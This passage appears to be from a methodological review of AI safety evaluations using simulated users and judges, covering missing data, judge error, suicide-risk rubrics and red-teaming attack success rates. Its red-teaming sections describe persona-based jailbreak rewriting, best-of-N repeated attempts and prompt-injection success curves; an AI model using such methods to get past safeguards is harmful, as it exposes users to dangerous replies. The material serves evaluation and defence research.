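The software required an exact format, so it rejected usable answers if the model had added a word of explanation or some formatting. Several of the rejected answers contained low loneliness scores. DeepSeek's averages for older adults were already below the human averages, so including those answers would probably have widened the gap.

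The missing answers could also change the study's main result for DeepSeek. Loneliness scores range from 3 to 9, so the nine answers missing in Italy leave the average for that prompt uncertain by 9/50 × 6, or 1.08 points. The average over all three versions of the prompt is uncertain by a third of that, or 0.36 points. DeepSeek's estimate of the gap between older and younger Italians was within 0.03 points of the human figure, but the missing answers make it impossible to know whether the model was that accurate. The researchers had decided beforehand to withhold confidence intervals for any result that depended on a group with fewer than 45 valid answers.

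### Bounds on the missing conversations

The evaluator can bound the effect of the lost conversations without knowing anything about them. The rate among all 1,100 conversations would be 3.6% (40/1,100) if none of the 100 lost ones contained a harmful reply, and 12.7% (140/1,100) if all of them did. The gap between these bounds always equals the share lost, here 9.1 percentage points, so launching more conversations narrows it only if a smaller share is lost.

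*Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* combines this uncertainty with sampling error into a total margin of error, which is the square root of the largest mean squared error that the missing answers could produce. With the clustered standard error of 1.6 points from the sampling example, the total margin for the reported 4% is about 8.9 points, almost all of it from the missing conversations.

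The paper also derives the estimate with the smallest total margin, which is the midpoint between the bounds. In the example, that is 8.2%, with a total margin of about 4.8 points. In a tied two-way election, the midpoint and the ordinary estimate are both 50%, so pollsters lose little by reporting the ordinary estimate. For a rare harm, the two are far apart because the midpoint treats half of the lost conversations as harmful. The midpoint limits the worst-case error, but it is a poor estimate of the rate if most of the lost conversations failed because a server went down.

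Knowing why conversations failed can narrow the bounds a lot. Suppose the evaluator learns from the logs that a server outage cut off 60 of the 100 at random, and that the simulated user refused to continue in the other 40. The evaluator could reasonably assume a 4% harm rate for the 60 and leave the 40 unknown, which would give bounds of 3.9% and 7.5%. Reading the unfinished transcripts might narrow them further, since some may already contain a harmful reply.

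Rerunning failed conversations lowers the reported loss rate but can introduce a bias that is harder to see. If a model usually refuses to play a suicidal person and eventually agrees, the successful attempt may be the mildest version of that person. Retrying after a server outage is much safer. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) let models retry invalid answers up to twice, and 19,410 of the 19,510 final records passed the checks. Readers can't tell from a final count like this how often the first attempt failed, so an evaluator who allows retries should report both figures.

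An evaluator can also calculate the result with and without the doubtful conversations. *PersonaChatBench* audited 8,115 conversations and classified 7.7% as invalid because of the simulated user's behaviour. Restricting the analysis to valid, completed conversations changed the chatbots' scores by between −0.3 and +2.5 points and hardly affected their ranking. The share of invalid conversations was similar for every persona, at 6.8–9.1%. These results are reassuring for this comparison, but losing conversations may affect the measured rate of a rare harm more than it affects trip-planning scores.

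### How the answer format changes the result

After a conversation ends, software has to turn the text into data, which some evaluations do with a list of phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming studies, describes a rule that counts any reply containing a listed phrase as a refusal. If "I'm sorry" is on the list, "I'm sorry you can't sleep, two pills should be fine" counts as a refusal. The review found only three studies that used human annotators to decide what was harmful.

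Asking a language model for a label avoids some of these mistakes, but the answer format matters. Doudkin gave simulated respondents survey questions with several possible answers and had them either list every option that applied or estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, that each option applied.

When simulated respondents made lists, some options disappeared from the results entirely. The main analysis covered three surveys and several models, and counted each option once for every model that answered, giving 128 cases. In 66 of them, no respondent in a panel of up to 500 chose the option. Two of five models produced no American who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. No option disappeared when the models gave probabilities, but this is almost guaranteed, since even a 1% probability keeps an option in the results.

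On the two surveys without a limit on choices, asking for probabilities instead of lists reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. On a German survey that allowed at most two choices, it increased the error by 10.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.5 points for GPT-4o-mini. The models' probabilities added up to more than six choices per person, while real people made 1.9 on average. After Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to fit the limit, they were more accurate than the lists for both models.

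The results also depended on how blank answers were interpreted. On a follow-up question, GPT-4o-mini returned an empty list in 131 of 324 cases. The probability format's advantage was 4.7 points if an empty list meant that the respondent had chosen nothing, but 1.6 points if it meant "none of the above".

A safety judge that ticks harms on a list might never tick the less common ones, and a list with no ticks could mean either that the conversation was safe or that the judge failed to answer. Requiring an explicit "no" for each harm would at least separate those two cases.

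### Correcting for judge errors

Even a judge that answers every question will sometimes be wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful conversations that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it labels harmless. The observed rate is a mixture of correct and false flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the correction:

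true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge in the illustrative evaluation has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate is (0.04 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 1.15%. Of the 1,000 conversations, about 11.5 are truly harmful, and the judge flags about 10 of them. It also flags about 30 of the 988.5 harmless ones, or 3%. Roughly three of every four flags are therefore false, even though the judge classifies about 97% of all conversations correctly.

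When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends far more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. If the sensitivity were only 0.80, the corrected rate would rise slightly, to 1.3%. If the specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would double to 2.3%, and at 0.96 it would be zero. An evaluator who estimated the specificity from 200 harmless transcripts would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, which would make the corrected rate uncertain by about 1.4 points, more than the rate itself. People can remove most of the false flags by reading all 40 flagged transcripts, but this won't reveal the harmful conversations that the judge missed.

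Judge errors can also hide progress. Suppose a new version of the chatbot lowers the observed rate from 4% to 3.5%. With the same judge, the corrected rate falls from 1.15% to 0.57%, so the developer has halved the harm while the published figure has fallen by only an eighth. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both versions. If the new version writes longer, more complicated replies and the judge's specificity falls by one point, the extra false flags will push the observed rate above 4%.

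The correction applies only to the conversations the judge saw. If 100 others were missing, the corrected rate would lie between 1.0% and 10.1%.

### How VERA-MH judges conversations about suicide

VERA-MH is a public test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Its judge doesn't simply decide whether a conversation was harmful. According to *VERA-MH*, it works through up to 35 questions, most of them requiring a yes or no, in five areas:

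- whether the chatbot noticed possible risk
- whether it asked about that risk
- whether it guided the person to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it respected the limits of its role as an AI

Within each area, the judge answers questions ordered from the most to the least severe failure. The first "yes" sets the rating to "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", depending on the failure, and the judge moves to the next area. A chatbot gets "Best Practice" only if the judge finds no failure in that area. A fourth rating, "Not Relevant", mainly covers conversations without any sign of risk. In early versions, the judge received the whole rubric at once and its developers couldn't tell why it had chosen a rating, whereas the sequence of questions lets them see which failure decided it.

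To validate the judge, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* simulated 90 conversations between ten personas and three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation, using the same questions as the judge. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
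|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.81 |
| Four different judge models, each with that majority | 0.77–0.82 |
| The four judge models with one another | 0.78 |
| Each judge model with itself over five runs | 0.92–0.98 |

The judge therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that doesn't make it accurate enough to count rare harms. Depending on the model, it caught 77–85% of the cases that most clinicians rated highly harmful. Its false-alarm rate, estimated roughly from the published counts, was about 6%. Clinicians gave one of the two milder ratings about 870 times, and GPT-4o rated 53 of these cases highly harmful.

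Missed failures and false alarms nearly cancelled out in this sample because serious failures were common. GPT-4o labelled 21.8% of its ratings highly harmful, compared with 23.9% for the clinicians. If only 1% of ratings deserved that label, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity would apply it to 6.7%, and nearly nine in ten of those labels would be wrong. Using these figures to correct the illustrative 4% would give a negative rate. The correction would then be unusable, either because of chance or because the judge's error rates differ in the new setting.

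Some of the judge's apparent errors may be the clinicians' own. The clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of the ratings, and their most common disagreement was between "High Potential for Harm" and "Best Practice". One answer can decide a rating, so two people who agree on almost everything may still give opposite ratings. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, and the study's authors hold equity in the company. Clinicians from elsewhere, without the same training, might agree less.

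The judge matched the clinicians better when the simulated person was at imminent risk or spoke openly about it. These differences are based on few conversations, but they matter because simulated users tend to disclose too much. A judge validated on their transcripts could be less reliable with a real person who only hints at suicide.

Both nonresponse and judge error can lead to a "Not Relevant" rating. If a simulated user refuses the role, every area gets this rating, as it would in a conversation without any risk. VERA-MH reports the share of irrelevant conversations separately and excludes them from the other percentages, so that harmless control personas do not make a chatbot look safer. However, this would also exclude a conversation in which both the chatbot and the judge miss a faint hint of suicide, which is the kind of failure the test is meant to detect.

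### When the simulator and the judge are related

A judge model's ratings of the chatbot are usually more reliable than the simulated user's inflated ones, but the two models may share blind spots if they come from the same family. Suppose models in that family recognise only certain ways of hinting at an overdose. The simulated user will tend to use those hints, and the judge will detect when the chatbot misses them. Checking the judge on these transcripts might give a sensitivity of 0.90, even though the judge would miss many of the less familiar hints in real conversations.

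Aquilina and colleagues used Qwen models for the simulated user, the judge and one of the six tested chatbots. They acknowledged that the judge might favour the Qwen chatbot, but repeating the analysis with another judge supported the same conclusions. It would take a second simulator to find out whether the Qwen user made some failures easier to provoke or notice.

Changing only one of the models is often not enough to identify the cause of a difference in results. OpenAI's models did best with the personas in *PersonaChatBench*, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge or the simulated traveller preferred those models or whether their shorter replies explained the result. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians most closely, at 0.92, when judging conversations with GPT-4o. As far as the small sample could show, the other judges did almost as well on those conversations,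 so the conversations may have been easier to judge.

An evaluator can test for a shared error by using a simulator and a judge from each of two model families and having both judges label every conversation. If one judge flags three percentage points more conversations than the other with both simulators, that judge is stricter. If each judge flags 4% of conversations with its own family's simulator and 7% with the other's, the labels depend on whether the judge and simulator share a family. People still have to read some of the disputed transcripts to find out which labels were right.

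Using different companies' models for the simulated user and the judge reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge across 48,540 conversations. But both were also among the ten models it tested, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the judge's rules for interpreting conflicting evidence.

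Their checks tested the judge's consistency and accuracy separately. When Luna judged the same 240 cases three times, all three labels matched in 82.5% of them. In a separate review, the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Repeat runs can't replace expert review because a judge could give the same wrong label all three times.

Having several judges vote helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each flagged 3% of harmless conversations, independently of one another, requiring two votes to flag a conversation would cut the false flags to about 0.3%. In the VERA-MH study, however, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other more (0.87) than either did with the clinicians. Shared errors would produce this pattern, although the confidence intervals overlap.

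### The worst reply or the average

The evaluator must still combine the judge's labels into one number, and the method can change which chatbot looks safer. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 conversations of ten replies. The first gives one harmful reply in each of 40 conversations, while all ten of the second's replies are harmful in 10 conversations. If one harmful reply is enough to count a conversation as harmful, the rates are 4% and 1%, so the second chatbot looks safer. If the evaluator averages over all replies, the rates are 0.4% and 1%, and the first looks safer.

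Scoring a conversation by its worst reply suits harms that one message can cause, such as approval of a dangerous dose, but each additional reply gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless conversation. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags only 0.3% of harmless replies will flag about 3% of harmless ten-reply conversations, enough to produce the specificity of 0.97 in the earlier example. With 20 replies the figure is nearly 6%, so a chatbot can appear more dangerous just because its users stay longer.

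Averaging scores across a conversation reduces the effect of a single false flag, but also that of a single disastrous reply. If the judge scores harm from 0 to 10, a conversation with one 10 and nine zeros has the same average as one with ten mildly unwise replies, each scoring 1. The average is more informative about habits such as constant flattery, where the amount matters.

Neither method works well if the judge sees too little of the conversation. Aquilina and colleagues scored each reply separately, which shows when the chatbot starts to fail, but they included at most three earlier turns as context, which could miss a pattern that builds up slowly. *VERA-MH* notes that a response that is safe once may become harmful when the chatbot repeats it, and its judge reads the whole conversation.

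A judge that reads the whole conversation needs a rule for handling replies that contradict each other. For example, the chatbot might tell the nurse that two pills are fine, then correct itself in the next message. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give their judge written guidance on resolving such conflicts for each behaviour. For medication advice, a sensible rule would count the first reply as harmful despite the correction, because a real nurse might have closed the chat and taken the pills before seeing it.

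## Simulated red-teamers: what an attack success rate measures

A simulated red-teamer tries to elicit harmful replies, whereas an ordinary simulated user pursues what its scenario says a person wants and receives harmful replies only incidentally. The red-teamer adjusts its approach after each answer and tries again, and the evaluator usually keeps the attempts that worked. Its attack success rate therefore depends on how hard it searched as well as on the tested model. SIM-VAIL's simulated patients fall between the two types, since they stayed in character while trying to elicit a failure.

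Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, nominally the share of attacks that the judge labels successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks. A goal is something harmful the attacker wants, such as approval for a dangerous dose, and many studies count it as met if any one of several attempts works. They treat the rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by three things: a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. Studies often don't state all three.

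### Whom the attacker represents

A real attacker could be a curious user who tries something once, a persistent abuser who keeps coming back, or a skilled attacker with their own software. A simulated red-teamer may match none of them, since it can keep trying for as long as it runs, using the kinds of attacks that one language model tends to write.

Giving a simulated attacker a persona doesn't settle what its success rate measures, because the rate can vary with the persona. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests from a public test set in the voice of different personas. GPT-4o was also the tested model and the judge, and each condition produced 2,000 rewritten requests. The success rate was 11% without a persona, 13% for each of two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor), and 18% and 28% for two experts. Across all nine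 conditions, it ranged from 8% to 28% with the same tested model and number of attempts.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six tested models. The average attack success rate was 15.3% without a persona and 25.7% with the more successful expert persona. The two ordinary-user personas scored slightly below the baseline, at 14.3% and 13.3%. Ordinary-user personas that the software invented as it went along produced the most varied wording of any condition but raised the success rate only to 16.0%, so more varied wording does not necessarily mean a much higher success rate.

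The simulated yoga instructor's attack success rate doesn't estimate how often real yoga instructors would succeed. Deng and colleagues (2025) write that their method is "not designed to realistically emulate" how people with these backgrounds would attack.

Human red-teamers vary too, partly with how they approach the task. In a study in the 2026 paper, 11 practitioners wrote their own personas. Ten wrote about themselves at least once, usually mentioning hobbies or background, while their invented characters tended to have special skills. The practitioners were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when writing in the first person. One said that writing "I" "felt too close and I kept pulling back". All 11 were surprised by some of the requests that the software built from their personas. The study is small, but it suggests that automated attackers try some requests that people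 avoid or don't think of.

### Success within k attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a simulated red-teamer that makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. The success rate among users is much lower if few of them make that many attempts. Suppose that, of a million users, 900 try once to get a certain harmful reply and 100 try 100 times each. About nine of the first group and 63 of the second will succeed, for a total of 72 people, or 0.007% of users. To calculate this rate, the developer needs to know how many people try and how often, which the red-teaming exercise doesn't measure.

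The formula also assumes every goal is equally hard. Suppose the evaluator in the illustrative example counts a persona as a success if any of its 20 conversations contains a harmful reply. If every conversation had the same 4% chance of a harmful reply, about 56% of the personas would count as successes. If all 40 harmful conversations came from six personas, only 12% would.

Real results also depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Probably some targets were much harder than others, or later attempts resembled earlier ones. The benchmark tests prompt injection, in which a third party,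 rather than the user, hides instructions in material the model reads.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences between goals. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unmet then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts, so results from n attempts per goal can predict the result for a larger number, N:

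success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n / N)^α

The researchers estimate α from how many attempts succeeded on each goal. A small α means many goals have success probabilities close to zero, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. For example, if an attacker meets 40% of its goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, it should meet about 70% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two tested models and two judges. Using data from 100 attempts, its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Estimating each request's probability separately and applying the simple formula gave an error of 12.04 points, because any request that failed in all 100 attempts was predicted never to succeed. The ranking of attackers also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini,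 one attacker did worse than another on the first attempt but had a higher success rate by the 15th.

### Budgets, stopping rules and best results

"Attack success rate" can refer to very different quantities in different studies. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. The new method generated 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival generated only one. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

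Repeating the same request many times can produce a high attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and the judge found at least one success for 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods with a similar number of attempts, the best method scored 88% against the same model. The five-point gap is approximate because the two studies used different judges, but a new attack method should at least outperform plain repetition.

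The stopping rule matters when a study divides successes by attempts. Suppose an attacker has two goals and up to 100 attempts at each. Attempts at the first goal work half the time, and attempts at the second never work. If the attacker uses all 200 attempts, about 50 succeed, for a rate of 25%. If it stops working on a goal once it succeeds, it makes about two attempts at the first goal and 100 at the second, for a rate of about 1%. If the study instead divides goals achieved by goals attempted, the rate is 50% under either rule.

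Choosing the best result from many attempts also selects for the judge's mistakes, as does scoring a conversation by its worst reply. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies and its errors are independent, then with 392 harmless replies per goal it would record a success for about a third of the goals. Switching judges can also reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge considered successful on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model acting as judge gave 64% and 36%.

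Some "successes" aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in the set of 160 and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list reflects a specification error, which counting attempts carefully doesn't fix.

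Developers' own reports are hard to compare for the same reasons. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 on a different test. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when the earlier Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

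### People and automated attackers

The largest of these comparisons, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges, most of which involved getting a language model to reveal protected information. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the platform that hosts the challenges.

Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Those who fully automated their work solved 76.9%, and those who combined automated and manual work solved 63.1%. The groups also differed in number of attempts, with an average of 472.5 in automated sessions and 8.0 in manual ones. When manual users succeeded, they were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated sessions.

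Users chose their own method, so this isn't a fair test of automation. People who can write attack software may be better attackers anyway, and Mulla and colleagues note that users had more reason to automate when a challenge was hard. The labels are also partly circular, because the researchers had no record of who used software and inferred it from behaviour. They initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. The automated group consists of people, many of whom also made attempts by hand, so the study provides little evidence about a language model attacking alone.

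In the same data, the success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Users succeeded in 1.97% of attempts but eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. One very difficult challenge accounted for about a quarter of all attempts, which lowered the per-attempt rate.

Automation did best on challenges that required trying many variations, while people sometimes did better when a challenge needed a creative leap. This evidence is thin, since several challenges had only one or two automated solutions. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 75% of the time with strategies devised by people and 78% with its own. The two sets of strategies may still have exposed different failures, and researchers would have to compare the failures themselves to know.

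Even the human average is hard to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the average, while automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts. In a fairer comparison, researchers would randomly assign testers of known skill to work with or without a simulated red-teamer, use the same goals and judge for both groups, and report results both at equal cost and for an equal number of attempts.

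### The same attacker, run again

An automated attacker may succeed in one session and fail in another even when nothing has changed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that success rates are specific to a session and that auditors may be unable to reproduce them.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured this variation by running four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server. The server had three known weaknesses, and a run counted as a full success if the model exploited all three.

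| Attacking model | Full successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 |

Earlier studies of this kind typically used between one and ten runs per model. With three runs, GPT-4o-mini would have had about an 18% chance of succeeding in all three and a 9% chance of failing in all three. Even Erdem's 100 runs leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%.

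The runs also failed for different reasons. Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of turns in 23. An overloaded service cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and an early draft of the paper misreported these errors as safety refusals. Claude also ran with a higher randomness setting than the others, so its score isn't strictly comparable. The percentages don't carry over to chatbots, because attacking a server is a different task from talking to one. But an evaluator can easily repeat a whole red-teaming exercise and report how many failures recur, as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes.

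### Finding a failure and finding nothing

One confirmed harmful reply is enough to show that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it doesn't depend on a rate. Confirmed successes also give a lower bound on what a determined attacker can find. If a simulated red-teamer met 30 of 100 goals, an attacker who could do everything it did could meet at least those 30. The bound applies only to that version of the model and those goals, and it doesn't measure how many users will try to meet them.

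Finding no weaknesses is much weaker evidence than a successful attack, because the attacker may be bad at finding them. All three weaknesses were present in each of Erdem's 400 runs, yet 173 runs missed at least one. An evaluator could use this design to test a red-teamer on a model with known failures before trusting a finding of no failures in a new model.

The attack success rate also depends on the type of attacker. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed attacks almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attackers that adapted to the model's replies. Testing with only the fixed attacks would have made both models look much safer than they were.

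Even a good attacker can miss a failure that is rare per attempt but matters once millions of people use the system. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 1,000 independent test attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, but 90,000 attempts after release will almost certainly include at least one success. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate for this attacker and these goals, and a stronger attacker can exceed it.

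In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from tests that find no harmful output. They estimate the probability that each request would produce harmful output, even if that probability is tiny, instead of recording only whether one reply was harmful. They then use the ten highest probabilities in the test to extrapolate how high the maximum would be among many more requests. The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

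Forecasts of misuse across 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether a rare failure deserves more attention, but too imprecise to certify that a model is safe. The method also assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues studied attackers who didn't adapt. An attacker who invents a new approach after release breaks that assumption. So does one with a goal the evaluator never listed, which is another case of coverage error.

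## Simulated results set against human results

An evaluator can measure the combined effect of these errors by running the same evaluation twice, once with people and once with simulated users. If people in the illustrative example got a harmful reply in 7% of conversations and simulated users got one in 4%, the three-point gap would be the simulation's total bias, apart from any judge mistakes that affected both runs equally.

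The overall rate of harmful replies is only one result to compare. A developer may also want to know which users get the most of them, whether a new warning reduces them, or which of two chatbots is safer. A simulator can be right about one of these results and wrong about another.

### Success rates

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of tau-bench's shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was always the customer-service agent. A task succeeded if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and told the customer everything they needed to know.

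To select the tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer five times per task. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The average with American participants was 45.2%.

That gap of under five points looks reassuring, but it hides larger errors in both directions. The researchers measured these with a calibration error like the one in the User-Sim Index:

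calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of w × |success with people − success with simulated users|

Here w is the level's share of the human attempts. The vertical bars remove the sign, so an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 points. Tasks that never succeeded with simulated customers succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

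Part of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that fails all five attempts might still succeed on a sixth with the same simulator. If every success rate were equally likely beforehand, such tasks would succeed about 14% of the time in new runs. That is still less than half the human rate of 30.8%, and the same calculation predicts 57% for tasks at the 60% level, far above the human rate of 39.0%.

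Changing the simulator also changed the result. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake the nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

Even when the success rates match, the failures may have different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human failures, often because the customer misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. Simulated customers followed their instructions more precisely, so the agent's mistakes were the main remaining source of failure.

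A safety evaluator can't dismiss failures caused by the user. The night-shift nurse in the earlier example didn't mention the wine, but the chatbot could have asked about it.

### Differences between groups

The study's American participants were either White people who mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who mostly spoke African American English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 of the African American English speakers were that old.

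The simulation could not reveal this gap because the simulated customers had no dialect or background. One set of simulated results represented everyone, and its calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American English speakers. The agent performed the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of tasks for African American English speakers and 25.2% for the others. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that the wording of their messages caused these differences.

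Success rates for participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city from each country reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

In surveys, models have the opposite problem and exaggerate the importance of the demographic profile they are given. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the profiles of real respondents and had them answer questions from the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey as people with those profiles. The models reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well, especially when asked for probabilities instead of single answers.

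The simulated answers for particular groups were much less accurate. The researchers divided people by traits such as education or political views and calculated the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups on each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the values survey. The wrong group scored highest in 50% of its cases on the American survey and 72% on the values survey. In 28% of cases on the values survey, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where the human gap was 10 points or less, and this figure reached 41% for other models.

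Chance probably accounts for some of the inflation. The human figures came from the full surveys, but only about 100 simulated respondents answered each question. If seven groups of 14 people all had a true share of 20%, the highest and lowest sampled shares would still differ by nearly 30 percentage points on average.

Chance can't explain the most extreme results. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. Chance would produce about 6% in a sample of this size. As Chen and colleagues point out, a team relying on the simulation would wrongly conclude that trust in banks is sharply polarised.

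A safety evaluation whose simulated users have no assigned age would miss any extra risk to older people. If the simulated users are instead told "you are 78", they might all act confused and trusting, and the developer might then build protections for a problem that mainly affects other people.

### Effects of a change

Developers also use simulated users to predict how people will respond to a change, such as a more cautious tone. The *Rel-A.I.* study tested a similar change with 50 people. They saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, so there were 15 reliance rates, one for each subject at each level of certainty.

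Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated a human study of reliance with open language models in place of the participants. They mainly examined how reliance changed with the subject. People's reliance changed little, differing by an average of 4.6 points between any two subjects at the same level of certainty, so an evaluator who assumed that the subject made no difference would be wrong by that amount on average.

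Mistral Small, the best model in the more carefully controlled version of the test, was wrong by 8.3 points, a larger error than assuming no effect would have produced. The researchers calculated that a repeat of the study with new people would differ from the original by about 3.5 points. They assumed that each choice was independent because the original study didn't release individual answers.

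Small effects are hard to predict, and a simulator that never reacts to anything can score well on them. In another version of the test, the smallest model chose to look up every answer, regardless of the subject or the agent's certainty. Its average error for the effect of subject was 4.6 points, compared with 10.3 to 12.4 for the other three models.

The effect of certainty was much larger, and some models barely showed it. On college mathematics, people relied on the agent 90.1% of the time when it sounded certain and 14.6% when it sounded unsure. For Phi-3.5-mini, the rates were 94.8% and 83.3%. A developer using this model to test whether more cautious wording would reduce overreliance might wrongly conclude that it hardly helps.

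Wang and Hu also tested what the models were reacting to by pairing each question with agents described as specialists in each of the five subjects. Mistral Small relied on a confident specialist 13.3 points more often when the specialty matched the question. This difference did not show in the averages over all questions, where the model relied on a confident mathematics specialist about as often as on a confident law specialist.

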